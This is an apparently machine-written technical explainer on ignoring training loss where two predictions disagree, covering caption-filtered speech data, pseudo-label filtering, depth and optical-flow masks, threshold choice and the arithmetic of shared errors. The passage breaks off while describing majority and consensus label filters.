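# Ignoring the training loss where two predictions disagree

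## What it means to ignore a loss where two predictions disagree

Training a machine-learning model usually means giving it inputs together with the answers it should produce, and those answers are often partly wrong. They may come from another model, from an easily collected source such as television subtitles, or from a physical assumption that holds for most of a picture but not all of it. One remedy is to obtain a second prediction of the same quantity, compare the two, and ignore the answer during training wherever they conflict.

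The oldest clear case comes from speech recognition. In *Improving Acoustic Models by Watching Television* (1997), Witbrock and Hauptmann wanted more speech to train Sphinx-II, Carnegie Mellon University's recogniser. Careful transcripts took a lot of labour, while American television broadcast speech all day with closed captions. The captions were poor transcripts, with a word error rate (the number of words substituted, inserted or left out, as a share of the words actually spoken) of 15.7% when compared with professional ones. The recogniser, trained on a Wall Street Journal speech database, had a much higher error rate of 62.2% on television news.

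Witbrock and Hauptmann reasoned that the two sources made largely independent errors, so a passage where they matched was very probably right. They aligned the two texts, found runs of at least three matching words, and dropped the first and last word of each run because the recogniser might have misplaced their boundaries in the audio. The remaining words went into the training set and made up 4.5% of the spoken words, or about 2.7 minutes per hour of broadcast. Adapting the recogniser to 2,987 such phrases lowered its error rate on a separate half-hour news show from 62.2% to 59.5%.

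That is a small gain from very little data, and Witbrock and Hauptmann acknowledged that the rule picks out speech the recogniser already gets right. They also worried that their starting model fitted television so badly that almost any exposure to it would have helped. A follow-up, *Improving acoustic models with captioned multimedia speech* (Jang and Hauptmann, 1999), was somewhat reassuring. It extracted 131.4 hours of speech in the same general way and lowered the error rate of a much better recogniser from 32.82% to 31.19%. A recogniser trained only on 70.7 hours of this speech reached 32.7%, about the same as the existing system.

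In *Light supervision in acoustic model training*, Nguyen and Xiang (2004) also required three or more matching words in a row, but they kept 702 hours, or 72%, of their captioned broadcasts. Adding this speech to 141 hours of existing training data reduced the number of word errors by 13%.

Recognisers had improved in seven years, but Nguyen and Xiang credit the success to deliberately weighting their recogniser's language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is, heavily towards the captions. This weighting helps the recogniser recover many caption words it would otherwise have got wrong, but presumably it also leads the recogniser to sometimes confirm a caption word that nobody spoke. The check became less independent, but the retention rate (the share of the data that still counts) was much higher. The 13% shows that this trade-off helped overall, but not how many bad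 captions were kept.

### Losses, targets and zeros

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's prediction is from its target, the value it should have produced. In Google's *Linear regression* tutorial, a model predicts that a 2,370-pound car gets 23.1 miles per gallon. The car actually gets 24, so the squared loss is (24 − 23.1)² = 0.81. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each of the model's internal numbers changes, and adjusts those numbers slightly to reduce the loss.

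Suppose the model predicts 23.1 and a clerk typed the target as 14 instead of 24. The squared error rises from 0.81 to 82.81. Its gradient with respect to the prediction, 2 × (prediction − target), changes from −1.8 to +18.2, so the mistyped target pulls the prediction about ten times as hard as the correct one, and in the opposite direction. The loss alone doesn't show whether the prediction or the target is wrong.

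Many targets today are pseudo-labels, meaning that they come from a model rather than from a person or a measuring instrument. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes pseudo-labelling as training on predictions used as temporary labels for unlabelled examples. The model that supplies the targets is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. They can be different models or the same network at two points in its training.

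A student can learn its teacher's mistakes. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) transcribed 54 hours of banking calls with several sizes of the Whisper speech recogniser, then trained a student on the transcripts in the ordinary way. The student reproduced nearly 100% of the teacher's wrong words. Its error rate on new calls was between 17% and 32%, depending on the teacher, against 10% for the same student trained on true transcripts. Large networks have the capacity to fit wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that image classifiers could fit completely random labels perfectly, while doing no better than chance on new images.

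Flawed targets can still be useful. Kumar and colleagues' student started at 66% error on banking calls, so even the worst teacher's labels helped it a lot. But in *Lattice-based lightly-supervised acoustic model training*, Fainberg, Klejch and colleagues (2019) made a recogniser worse by adapting it to Scottish Parliament debates using the raw subtitles. The subtitles were heavily paraphrased, with an error rate of about 55% on the test recordings. The recogniser was already better than its targets, at 30.0%, and its error rate rose to 33.2%.

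The pattern of labelling mistakes matters as well as their number. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) corrupted the training labels of a small classifier that sorts messages such as support tickets. With clean labels, it was right 86.9% of the time. Replacing a fifth of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing a fifth with the particular wrong option the classifier was already prone to choose lowered it by 7.4. These are single runs, and Khan and Misri could not say whether the extra damage came from concentrating the errors on one option or from that option being plausible. Still, the direction makes sense, because random errors partly cancel out, while the model can learn consistent errors as a rule.

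Ignoring a target means multiplying its loss by zero. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on item i, which could be a pixel, a word or a whole example, and let mᵢ be 1 where two predictions agree and 0 where they conflict. The collection of these ones and zeros is the disagreement mask, and the loss that drives training becomes

L = Σ mᵢℓᵢ / Σ mᵢ

*CrossEntropyLoss*, the usual classification loss in the widely used programming library PyTorch, has a setting that ignores any target the programmer marks. An ignored target "does not contribute to the input gradient", and the loss is averaged over only the remaining targets. Leaving an example out of the training set, as the caption projects did, has the same effect.

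A zero in the mask gives the model no information about the right answer for that item. The model still makes a prediction there, and that prediction still changes during training, but only as a side effect of what the model learns from other items. Masking also shrinks the denominator of the average loss, so each remaining item counts for more. If 4.5% of items remain, each has about 22 times the weight it would have had in the full average.

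A mask can reduce the loss at a pixel without removing it entirely. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) deals with microscope images in which annotators left some cells unmarked, so a model is penalized for correctly finding those cells. To reduce this penalty, the paper gives unlabelled pixels a weight of 0.05 and divides by the total weight. The method doesn't use a second prediction, but it calculates the loss in the same way as a soft disagreement mask.

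### Three arrangements

Methods that compare two predictions differ in where the target comes from and in what does the checking.

In the caption projects, the recogniser checks each caption against its own output and learns only from those that pass. The recogniser is the internal model, meaning the model that learns, and the source of the captions is the external predictor. The mask can change during training because the internal model changes as it learns. Bada, Karsten and colleagues (2017) repeated the selection several times in *Data Selection in the Framework of Automatic Speech Recognition*. They trained a recogniser on 100 randomly chosen hours of subtitled British television, ran it over the entire collection, kept the 150 hours that best matched the subtitles, and retrained it. They then repeated the process with 200 and 300 hours. The error rate fell from 40.2% to 35.0%, but the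 amount of training data also tripled, so selection doesn't account for all of the improvement.

Ignoring the loss where two predictions disagree has the weakness Witbrock and Hauptmann saw. A model that selects its own training targets tends to keep those that match what it has already learned and reject those it most needs to learn from. *RePL* (2026), a method for labelling three-dimensional laser scans, also compares teacher and student, but it uses their agreement and confidence to find unreliable targets, which another network then corrects.

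Sometimes the target rests on an assumption about the world instead of coming from a model. For example, a network can learn depth from ordinary video without depth measurements. It predicts how far away each pixel is and how the camera moved between two frames. These predictions determine where each point should appear in the next frame, and the loss compares the point's colour in the first frame with the colour at that place in the next. The colour in the next frame is a sound target only if the scene is static. If a pedestrian takes a step, the assumption fails, and the loss pushes the network towards a wrong depth that happens to explain the movement.

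A second prediction can test, at each pixel, the assumption that the scene stands still. A separate network estimates optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel, without making that assumption. If this estimate differs from the flow implied by depth and camera motion by more than a set threshold, either something moved or one of the networks is wrong, and the mask removes the pixel in both cases. The training target is an observed colour, and a disagreement between the predictions is evidence that this colour belongs to a different point.

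The remaining possibility is that a separate model checks the targets, and the trained model plays no part in the check. Khan and Misri's data was made this way. A large language model wrote a message to fit a chosen answer. The same model then received only the message and the list of options and picked an option, and the row was kept only if the pick matched the intended answer. A classifier was later trained on these rows. Because the filter is fixed before training begins, a weak classifier cannot distort it.

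Ignoring the loss where two predictions disagree also means relying entirely on those predictions to decide where the loss counts, and in this case both came from passes of a single model. Khan and Misri point out that the screen cannot remove an error that both passes share. A language model from a different family later disagreed with 37 (3.5%) of the held-out labels, all of which had passed the screen. This does not establish which side was wrong on any of those items, but it shows that two passes of one model can agree where another model disagrees.

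### Agreement is not confidence

A more common filter needs only one prediction. Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer, and the training procedure can keep a pseudo-label only when the highest probability exceeds a threshold, often written τ. This filter takes little compute, and it works to the extent that the model assigns low probabilities to its wrong answers.

Confidence is often a poor guide to whether a prediction is right. In *When Confidence Fails*, Liu and Liu (2025) describe pixel-by-pixel image labelling networks whose right and wrong predictions both have probabilities near the top of the scale, so no threshold separates them well. The problem is worse when there are few true labels to train on. Raising the threshold τ also tends to remove pixels at borders and in complicated regions, where the model has most to learn.

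Comparing two predictions requires the predictors to make different mistakes, but neither has to detect its own. Two overconfident models can still catch each other's errors if those errors differ, and the theory of co-training studies when such agreement is good evidence. A model and a near copy of it will agree on their errors wherever the threshold is set. Khan and Misri's second pass falls between the two methods, because the model had a different task the second time, which catches slips in the writing, but had the same blind spots.

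A second model can also judge a prediction without making one of its own. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (2026) compares two filters for transcripts of police radio. One discards a transcript when the recogniser's average log-probability falls below −1. The other gives a language model the transcript and a description of the setting, and asks whether the transcript seems accurate. The language model has no access to the audio, so it can spot an implausible sentence but will miss an error that reads plausibly.

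### Wrong targets kept, right targets lost

Any of these filters can fail by keeping wrong targets or by dropping correct ones, and the evidence on disagreement masks consists mostly of measurements of these two failures. How many wrong targets a mask keeps depends on the shared-error rate, which is the chance that the second predictor repeats the target's mistake when the target is wrong. The false-drop rate is the chance that the mask drops a correct target because the second predictor differs from it.

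The 1997 project discarded about 95% of its correct caption words. Roughly 84 of every 100 words were right, and the rule kept 4.5. Few wrong words can have been kept, since the recogniser would have had to make the same mistake as the captioner in the middle of a matching run. The retention rate alone is not enough to work out how many correct words were discarded or how many wrong ones were kept. BBN's 72% could reflect a recogniser good enough to confirm most of the correct captions, or one so biased that it confirmed incorrect ones too, and probably some of both.

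A looser filter rejects less good data but admits more bad data. When Bada and colleagues admitted subtitles that matched the recogniser's output less and less closely, the resulting system's error rate first fell, because there was more data, and then rose, because the additional subtitles were bad. The point at which it starts to rise depends on how much data there is. Fainberg and colleagues suggest that filtering suits very large collections, where wrongly rejected material hardly matters, and BBN's results are consistent with this. In *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System*, Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues (2005) found that increasing the selected speech from about 2,100 hours to about 3,600 reduced the error rate only from 10.6% to 10.5%, so they tightened the rule to also require a short pause at each end of a phrase.

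When the targets are good, masking can do more harm than good. In *StreamHear* (2026), the teacher had already adapted to the subject matter, and discarding its least confident transcripts did not help at any setting. That was a confidence filter, but the same risk of wrongly discarding good targets applies to a disagreement mask. These mistakes are not random, because the mask removes whatever a weak checker gets wrong. The student can end up with plenty of easy material and almost none of the accents, moving objects or odd phrasings that the checker handles badly.

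## How the disagreement is measured and turned into a mask

To make a disagreement mask, a method converts two predictions of the same quantity to the same units, computes a distance between them and compares it with a threshold. It then applies the mask and averages the loss. The choices at each step affect which errors and how much good data the mask removes.

Suppose a camera moves 0.5 m sideways between two video frames, and a parked car is 10 m away. The camera's focal length, which determines how large things appear in its images, is 700 pixels. A static point shifts across the image by the focal length times the camera's movement, divided by the point's distance, so the car shifts by 700 × 0.5 / 10 = 35 pixels.

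If the car instead drives 0.2 m in the same direction as the camera, it moves only 0.3 m relative to the camera and shifts 21 pixels. A depth network trained on this video gets its lowest loss when it matches the car in one frame with the car in the next. The calculation assumes a static scene, so a 21-pixel shift requires a depth of 700 × 0.5 / 21 = 16.7 m. Without a mask, training pushes the network to predict that the car is 67% farther away than it is.

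An optical flow network doesn't assume a static scene, so it should estimate the true shift of 21 pixels. A correct depth of 10 m implies a shift of 35 pixels. The two differ by 14 pixels, so a mask with a threshold of 3 pixels removes the loss.

The mask works only while the depth prediction is roughly right. If the depth network has already learned to predict a wrong depth of 16.7 m, that depth implies a shift of 21 pixels. This matches the flow network's prediction, so the mask keeps the bad loss. The depth network has to learn roughly correct depths for moving cars some other way, such as from parked cars, before the mask can remove the bad loss.

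### Comparing motion and depth

Cameras also turn and move forwards, so real systems need a more general formula. Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *MonST3R*, a system that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from video, compute the flow implied by depth and camera motion as

F_cam(x) = π(D · K R K⁻¹ x + K T) − x

Here x is a pixel's position, D is its depth, K holds the focal length and image centre, and R and T are the camera's rotation and translation. K⁻¹ turns the pixel into a direction, and multiplying by D gives a point in space. R and T express that point relative to the second camera, K and π (division by distance) turn it back into a pixel, and subtracting x leaves the shift. The mask is then

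S(x) = 1 if ‖F_cam(x) − F_est(x)‖ < α, and 0 otherwise

where F_est comes from an existing flow network and α is the threshold. The distance is a smooth L1 norm, which squares small differences and grows in proportion to large ones.

MonST3R applies this mask after its network has run, while fitting one consistent set of depths and camera positions to the whole video. A flow loss pulls the implied flow towards the estimated flow wherever the mask is 1. On clips from the animated film *Sintel*, the error in the camera's path was 0.108 with the complete method, 0.132 without the mask and 0.140 without the flow loss. The flow loss therefore reduced this error about four times as much with the mask as without it. The mask made almost no difference to depth error (0.335 with it, 0.334 without).

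*D²USt3R* (Han, An and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison while training a network. It takes the true depths and camera positions from synthetic datasets, so the network being trained can't influence the mask. The printed formula marks a pixel as moving when the two flows differ by *less* than the threshold, but the loss needs the opposite, so this is presumably a mistake.

Both flows have to be measured in pixels of the same size. *DF-Net* (Zou, Luo and Huang, 2018) trained a depth network on images of 576 × 160 pixels together with a flow network on images of 1152 × 320, so a shift of 17.5 pixels in the smaller image is a shift of 35 in the larger one. Unless the method rescales one of the flows, a static scene seems to be moving everywhere.

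Depths are harder to compare than flows because a network that learns from a single moving camera can't distinguish a small, close scene from a large, distant one. If it doubles both the car's distance and the camera's movement, the implied shift is 700 × 1 / 20, which is still 35 pixels. The flow is unaffected, but two depth maps must be put on a common scale before they are compared.

Bian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Scale-consistent Depth and Ego-motion Learning from Monocular Video*, nevertheless compare depths, which saves them from training a flow network. Their method, SC-SfMLearner, uses the first frame's depth and the camera motion to calculate how far away each point should be in the second frame. Call this D₁, and let D₂ be the depth that the same network predicts there directly. The disagreement and the weight are

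d = |D₁ − D₂| / (D₁ + D₂), M = 1 − d

Dividing the absolute difference by the sum of the two depths keeps the disagreement between 0 and 1 and gives the same relative error the same score at 5 m and at 50 m. The journal version, *Unsupervised Scale-consistent Depth Learning from Video* (Bian, Zhan and colleagues, 2021), reports that this normalized difference worked better in practice than the absolute difference. ManyDepth, another depth network, applies a hard cut-off to a ratio of two depths.

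The soft weight M reduces the loss only mildly. Depths of 10 m and 9 m give a weight of 0.95, and the weight falls to a half only when one depth is three times the other. M also has little effect on the car in the example. A car 4 m long and 10 m away is 280 pixels wide, so when the static assumption puts its points 14 pixels from their true places, about 95% of them still land on the car. The depth there is also about 10 m, so the disagreement is near zero and the misleading loss keeps nearly its full weight. Bian and colleagues write that the mask can handle arbitrary object motions, but the formula doesn't support that claim for sideways motion. The mask works better at the edges of objects, where a point that should be at 10 m but lands on background at 40 m gets a weight of 0.4.

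### Choosing the threshold

Now suppose the car is parked and the model wrongly predicts a depth of 9 m. This implies a shift of 38.9 pixels, while the flow network correctly estimates 35. The difference is 3.9 pixels, so a 3-pixel threshold discards the loss that would have corrected the model. At this distance, the mask keeps the loss only if the predicted depth is already between about 9.2 m and 10.9 m.

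At 50 m, the same threshold is too high. A static point shifts 7 pixels and the driving car shifts 4.2. The difference of 2.8 pixels is below the threshold, so the mask keeps the loss, which trains the model to predict a depth of 83 m for the car.

A threshold that grows with the motion can reduce both problems. Meister, Hur and Roth (2017), in *UnFlow*, use one to find occluded pixels, which are points visible in one frame and hidden in the other. They estimate the flow from the first frame to the second, w_f, and back again, w_b. For a point visible in both frames the two should cancel, so the method keeps a pixel only if

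|w_f + w_b|² < 0.01 (|w_f|² + |w_b|²) + 0.5

This threshold allows a mismatch of 5 pixels when both flows are 35 pixels long, and about 0.7 pixels when nothing moves. *Unsupervised Deep Epipolar Flow for Stationary or Dynamic Scenes* (2019) makes the same forward and backward check but uses a fixed threshold of 3 in all its experiments.

The growing threshold works in each car example. It keeps the loss on the parked car that the model placed at 9 m and removes the loss on the driving car at both 10 m and 50 m. But it tolerates a mismatch of roughly 14% on large motions, so it also keeps the loss on slow objects. A car that moves only 0.05 m shifts 31.5 pixels instead of 35, which is within the threshold, so the loss trains the model toward a depth of 11.1 m.

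MonST3R uses a much looser threshold. During the fitting, Zhang and colleagues update the mask where a pixel's flow loss exceeds 50. If that figure is in pixels, the car in the example, at 14, would count as static. But the fitting starts from camera positions that may be far off, so a tight threshold would remove much of the static background.

### Comparing text and labels

For text, the usual distance is the word error rate, with one transcript as the reference. If the reference reads "turn left at the next light" and the other transcript omits "the", the rate is 1/6, or 16.7%. If the shorter transcript were the reference, the rate would be 1/5. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so researchers use the character error rate, which counts characters instead.

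Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *X-AuT*, used these rates to select data for shrinking a Chinese and English speech recogniser. They started with more than 280,000 hours of recordings that already had transcripts. They ran two strong recognisers on each recording, then put the transcript and both outputs into a common form, for instance by converting traditional Chinese characters to simplified ones and removing the separators inside numbers. Like rescaling for flow, this prevents false disagreements, such as between "1,000" and "1000".

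They then computed the error rate between each pair of texts and took the largest of the three. They used this number and a few rules for exact matches to assign every recording to one of nine tiers.

| Tier | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both recognisers match the transcript exactly |
| 2 | At least one of the three pairs of texts matches exactly |
| 3 | For Mandarin, the transcript and at least one recogniser's text have the same pronunciation |
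| 4 to 8 | A consistency vote passes, and the largest error rate is at most 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% respectively |
| 9 | The vote fails, the largest error rate is above 50%, or a recogniser's text is empty |

Tier 2 covers two different situations. If one recogniser matches the transcript and the other makes a mistake, the transcript is probably right. If the two recognisers match each other but not the transcript, that is evidence that the transcript is wrong. A high tier is therefore not always a sign of a good target.

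Zhang and colleagues trained only on tier 1, and they state that the tiers measure agreement rather than true quality. One of the two recognisers was also the teacher in their training and belongs to the same family as the student, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Exact matches are also less likely on long recordings. A recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong, independently of each other, transcribes a 5-word phrase perfectly 77% of the time but a 20-word sentence only 36% of the time. Tier 1 therefore favours short recordings, whatever the quality of their transcripts. X-AuT doesn't compare the tiers in training, so its results don't show whether a looser one would have done better.

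For classification, the simplest test is whether two models predict the same label. This can be misleading near a tie. If one model gives "sparrow" a probability of 0.51 and "finch" 0.49, and another gives the reverse, the labels conflict although the predictions hardly differ. The test also counts two models as agreeing when one gives "sparrow" 0.95 and the other gives it 0.40 and spreads the rest over many other birds, although these predictions differ much more.

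A finer measure of disagreement is the probability that the second model assigns to the first model's label. This probability is 0.49 in the near-tie and 0.40 in the apparent agreement. Dynamic Mutual Training (DMT), in which two networks train on each other's labels, bases its loss weights on this kind of probability.

*ReCalMatch* (Hong, He and colleagues, 2026) weights the loss on pseudo-labels for similar-looking species and breeds. It compares the network's internal representation of an image with text descriptions of each class's colour, shape and body parts, and each of the three comparisons gives a probability for the pseudo-label. The weight is the product of the classifier's confidence, its certainty, the average of the three probabilities, and exp(−ζv), where v is the variance of those probabilities and ζ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the weight.

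If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their variance is 0.14, and with ζ = 1 the last factor is 0.87, a reduction of only 13%. Three probabilities can't have a variance above 0.22, so this factor matters little unless ζ is well above 1. The average, 0.63, has a larger effect. The text descriptions come from outside the network, but the representation of the image comes from the network in training. An error in the network could therefore produce both a wrong label and a representation that supports it.

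### What to divide by

Suppose a mask keeps 40 of 100 pixels and each kept pixel has a loss of 0.2. Dividing the total by 40 gives 0.2, and dividing it by 100 gives 0.08. The choice matters because most methods add other losses to this one. Depth networks, for example, usually have a smoothness loss, which discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Dividing by 100 instead of 40 makes the smoothness loss count 2.5 times as much relative to the main loss.

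Published methods divide the masked loss by different counts. *Unsupervised Deep Epipolar Flow* divides by the number of pixels it keeps. Bian and colleagues divide by the number of points that land inside the second image, however low their weights, and Hong and colleagues divide by the size of the whole batch. Dividing by a count that doesn't depend on the mask reduces the influence of a batch in which the predictions conflict almost everywhere, which is sensible if such a batch is unreliable. Dividing by the number kept maintains the strength of the loss, but a batch with three surviving pixels then counts as much as one with thousands.

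### Why two predictions disagree

A large distance doesn't show which prediction is wrong. On the driving car, the target is bad because the static assumption is false there. On a blurred or blank surface, the flow network used as the checker may be wrong. On the parked car that the model placed at 9 m, the internal model is wrong. If someone forgets to rescale a flow field, the predictions disagree at every pixel even though both networks are right.

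Ignoring the loss is right only when the target is bad. If the checker is wrong, masking discards a good target. If the internal model is wrong, masking does more damage, the weakness Witbrock and Hauptmann saw. Mismatched units should be fixed in the code, since a mask only hides them.

*FLoTS-SLAM* (Du and Zhou, 2026) describes how errors in the internal model can cause large disagreements. The system tracks a camera and maps its surroundings from ordinary video, and it finds moving objects by comparing optical flow with the flow implied by camera motion and depth. Early in the calculation, its estimates of camera position and depth are poor, so static pixels also have large disagreements. If the system treats these pixels as moving, it suppresses the evidence it needs to improve its estimates, so the disagreements stay large and the pixels stay suppressed.

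Du and Zhou's remedy is to look at the whole image. A moving object affects some of the pixels, while a badly placed camera affects nearly all of them, so they use the median disagreement r̄ to adjust how seriously the system takes each individual one, r:

ψ(r) = β r² + (1 − β) log(1 + r²), β = sigmoid(τ − r̄)

When the median is far above the set level τ, β is close to 0 and the logarithm compresses the disagreement, so a gap of 4 pixels counts as 2.8. When the median is low, β is close to 1 and the same gap counts as 16. The method needs enough static background, because if a passing lorry fills most of the frame, the median mostly reflects the disagreement on the lorry.

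Du and Zhou checked the masks on video clips in which every pixel of the moving objects is labeled. The average overlap (the area shared by the mask and the labels, divided by the area covered by either) was 0.73, compared with 0.54 for DROID-W, a system that looks for inconsistent image features, and 0.46 for MonST3R.

A more accurate mask improved camera tracking only slightly. On nine indoor sequences, the complete system had an average error of 2.06 cm, and replacing its method of finding moving pixels with DROID-W's raised the error to 2.16 cm. Leaving uncertainty out of the joint fitting of camera positions and depths raised it to 3.62 cm. These rooms have plenty of static background, so a rough mask provides most of the benefit.

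### Ignore, down-weight, replace or penalise

Where UnFlow ignores the image loss, only the smoothness loss constrains the flow, so a masked pixel tends to take on the motion of its neighbours. This is reasonable for a hidden strip of wall next to visible wall, but it is a poor guess when the mask covers a whole car surrounded by road.

Down-weighting, as in SC-SfMLearner, keeps some of the information when the mask is wrong. Du and Zhou object that it leaves the bad target in place. Their system fits a separate depth for every pixel, and little besides the flow constrains that depth. Even with a weight of 0.1, the best depth for the driving car is still close to 16.7 m, except where a prior depth estimate pulls it back. The objection is weaker for a neural network, which uses the same parameters for every pixel, so a few low-weight pixels have little influence on them.

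Du and Zhou avoid this by replacing the target. Their system first estimates the camera's position from the pixels least likely to be moving, with the depths held fixed. For the pixels most likely to be moving, it then replaces the observed position with the one a static point would have. In the example, the target for the car changes from 21 pixels to 35. Because the new target initially matches the prediction exactly, it doesn't change the camera or depth estimates at first, but it does resist later changes to them.

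D²USt3R makes the opposite replacement. Han and colleagues want the network to match a point on the car in one frame to the same point in the other, so for moving pixels they find the match with optical flow and take the target from it. Pixels that fail a forward-backward consistency check get no replacement. A flow error that passes the check becomes an error in the target, whereas under plain masking it would only have excluded a pixel from the loss.

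FLoTS-SLAM replaces targets only if the suspect pixels disagree much more than the trusted ones, and it postpones the replacement if the corrections start to push the camera steadily in one direction. Without these conditions, the tracking error was 2.37 cm, compared with 2.23 cm with no replacement. The difference is small, but it suggests that careless replacement can do more harm than keeping the doubtful target with a low weight.

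DF-Net instead trains on the disagreement. Zou and colleagues add a loss equal to the distance between the flow from the flow network and the flow computed from depth and camera motion, so that each network corrects the other. On KITTI, a set of driving videos, this lowered the average relative depth error from 0.160 to 0.150. The share of pixels with seriously wrong flow on the KITTI 2015 test set fell from 30.0% to 25.7%. The average flow error on that benchmark's training images hardly changed (8.95 pixels without the loss, 8.98 with it).

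This is the best response when one of the models is wrong and the scene is static. The parked car at 9 m gets a correction instead of a zero. On the driving car it is harmful, because it pushes the depth towards a false 16.7 m and the flow towards a false 35 pixels. Zou and colleagues therefore apply the loss only to pixels that pass a forward-backward check on both kinds of flow, and they show examples in which the check on the implied flow finds moving cars. For the driving car in our example, though, that check would find only a strip about 14 pixels wide at one end, because everywhere else the implied flow leads to another part of the car at the same depth and back again.

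### How a model can escape the loss

If the mask depends on the model's own predictions, gradient descent can lower the loss either by improving those predictions or by changing them so that the mask removes the difficult pixels.

The mathematics is simple when the mask can take values between 0 and 1. If the loss L is the weighted average Σmᵢℓᵢ / Σmᵢ, then its rate of change with respect to one pixel's weight is

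∂L/∂mₖ = (ℓₖ − L) / Σmᵢ

The rate of change of the loss with respect to a pixel's weight is positive when that pixel's loss is above average, so training reduces the weight. If the method divides by the total number of pixels N instead, the rate of change is ℓₖ/N, which is never negative. Training then tends to reduce every weight, and a mask that removes every pixel gives a loss of zero.

Jonschkowski, Stone and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *What Matters in Unsupervised Optical Flow*, where their mask for hidden pixels depended smoothly on the predicted flow. Letting the gradient pass through the mask consistently worsened the results or made training diverge. They stopped the gradient at the mask, so the software treated the mask's weights as fixed numbers when calculating how to adjust the network. This eliminated the divergence and improved the results.

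The other solution is to penalize masking. UnFlow adds a constant penalty for each hidden pixel, to rule out the outcome where every pixel counts as hidden. But its mask switches abruptly between 0 and 1, so a tiny change in the network usually changes neither the mask nor the penalty. The penalty makes sense in a method that compares whole solutions, but it probably contributes little to ordinary gradient training. An abrupt mask also has less need of a penalty, because no gradient passes through it.

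A penalty has an effect when the mask is gradual. *Competitive Collaboration* (Ranjan, Jampani and colleagues, 2018) trains a separate network to output the probability m that each pixel is static. Static pixels train the depth and camera networks, and the rest train a flow network, so pixels where the predictions disagree still contribute to training. A term proportional to −log m pulls the probability towards 1. Leaving aside the other terms, the network minimises mℓ − λ log m for a pixel with loss ℓ, and the best value is m = λ/ℓ, up to a maximum of 1. Pixels with a loss below λ keep their full weight, and a pixel with a loss of 3λ keeps a third of it. The method alternates between training the mask network and training the others, so that the depth network can't alter the mask while learning from it.

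FLoTS-SLAM prevents the same problem with a similar term. It chooses each pixel's uncertainty σ to minimise ψ/(2σ²) + log σ. Without log σ, infinite uncertainty would minimise the expression at every pixel. The best σ² for a pixel considered alone is ψ.

SC-SfMLearner also penalizes masking, although the penalty is meant to keep the scale of the depths consistent. Its total loss includes 0.5 times the average of the depth disagreement d, and the weight on each pixel's image loss ℓ is 1 − d, so each pixel contributes (1 − d)ℓ + 0.5d. Increasing d lowers this sum only where ℓ is above 0.5, which happens only at pixels where the colours and patterns match very badly.

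If the mask has a hard threshold, neither a stopped gradient nor a penalty helps the parked car at 9 m. Both keep the model from learning to create disagreement to avoid the loss, but this car is masked because its predicted depth is wrong, and the mask removes the loss that would correct it. Delaying the mask until the predictions are good enough to compare does help. Zou and colleagues train their networks separately before combining them, and Zhang and colleagues turn on MonST3R's flow loss only when its average value is below 20, by which time the camera positions are roughly right. After that, correcting a parked car still outside the range of 9.2 m to 10.9 m depends on its neighbours and on other parked cars in the training videos.

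## What theory says agreement proves

When two predictions match, either both are right or both have made the same mistake. How much a match proves depends on how often they share mistakes, and most of the theory consists of conditions that make shared mistakes rare.

### The arithmetic of a mask

Let e be the share of targets that are wrong. The mask keeps a wrong target with probability a, the shared-error rate, and drops a correct one with probability b, the false-drop rate. It therefore keeps

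share kept = (1 − e)(1 − b) + e·a

and the error rate among the targets it keeps is

error among kept = e·a / [(1 − e)(1 − b) + e·a]

The error rate among the kept targets is lower than e only if a is smaller than the share of targets kept. Subtracting e·a from both sides and dividing by 1 − e gives a < 1 − b, so the mask has to keep wrong targets less often than it keeps correct ones.

Suppose 1,000 photographs each show one of ten bird species. The target labels are wrong on 200 of them (e = 0.2), and the model that checks the labels is wrong 10% of the time. If the checker's errors are independent of the target's and spread evenly over the nine wrong species, it disagrees with 80 of the 800 correct labels, and the mask keeps the other 720. On the 200 mislabelled photographs, the checker is wrong about 20 times. It picks the same wrong species as the target in a ninth of those cases, so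 the mask keeps about two wrong labels. In total, the mask keeps 72% of the photographs, and 0.3% of the kept labels are wrong.

Classifiers don't spread their errors evenly, because some species look alike. If every species has one lookalike and both predictors choose it whenever they are wrong, all 20 wrong labels are kept and 2.7% of the kept labels are wrong, even though the two predictors err independently.

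Now suppose the checker is still wrong on 100 photographs, but each error repeats one of the target's. It matches every correct label, so b is 0, and half of the wrong labels, so a is 0.5. The mask keeps 900 photographs, and 100 of them (11%) have wrong labels.

| Use of the checker | a | b | Share kept | Error among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | – | 100% | 20% |
| Mask, independent errors, spread evenly | 0.011 | 0.10 | 72% | 0.3% |
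| Mask, independent errors, same lookalike | 0.10 | 0.10 | 74% | 2.7% |
| Mask, all the checker's errors repeat the target's | 0.50 | 0 | 90% | 11% |
| Checker's output replaces the target | – | – | 100% | 10% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three masked cases. The mask that keeps 90% of the photographs is the worst of the three, though someone who saw only the retention rates would probably prefer it. This mask is even worse than using the checker's output as the target, because the 100 photographs it discards are exactly those on which the checker is right and the target is wrong.

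With independent errors, the choice between masking and replacing the target is harder. Masking leaves 722 photographs with almost no errors, while replacement leaves 1,000 with 100 errors. The better choice depends on how much data there is and how much the errors harm training. If the checker is the model being trained, replacement isn't a real option, because a model gets no correction from training on its own output.

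How many correct labels masking removes for each wrong one also depends on how accurate the targets were. At e = 0.2, the independent checker removes 198 wrong labels and 80 correct ones. At e = 0.02, the same checker removes about 20 wrong labels and 98 correct ones, or about five correct labels for each wrong one.

For depth or optical flow, loosening the threshold raises a and lowers b until a = 1 and b = 0, which is the same as using no mask.

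### Several checkers

In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011, originally 1999), Brodley and Friedl worked out how voting among several checkers affects the two kinds of mistake. They trained different learning algorithms on part of a dataset and used them to classify the rest. A majority filter drops a label if more than half of the checkers disagree with it, and a consensus filter drops it only if all of them do.

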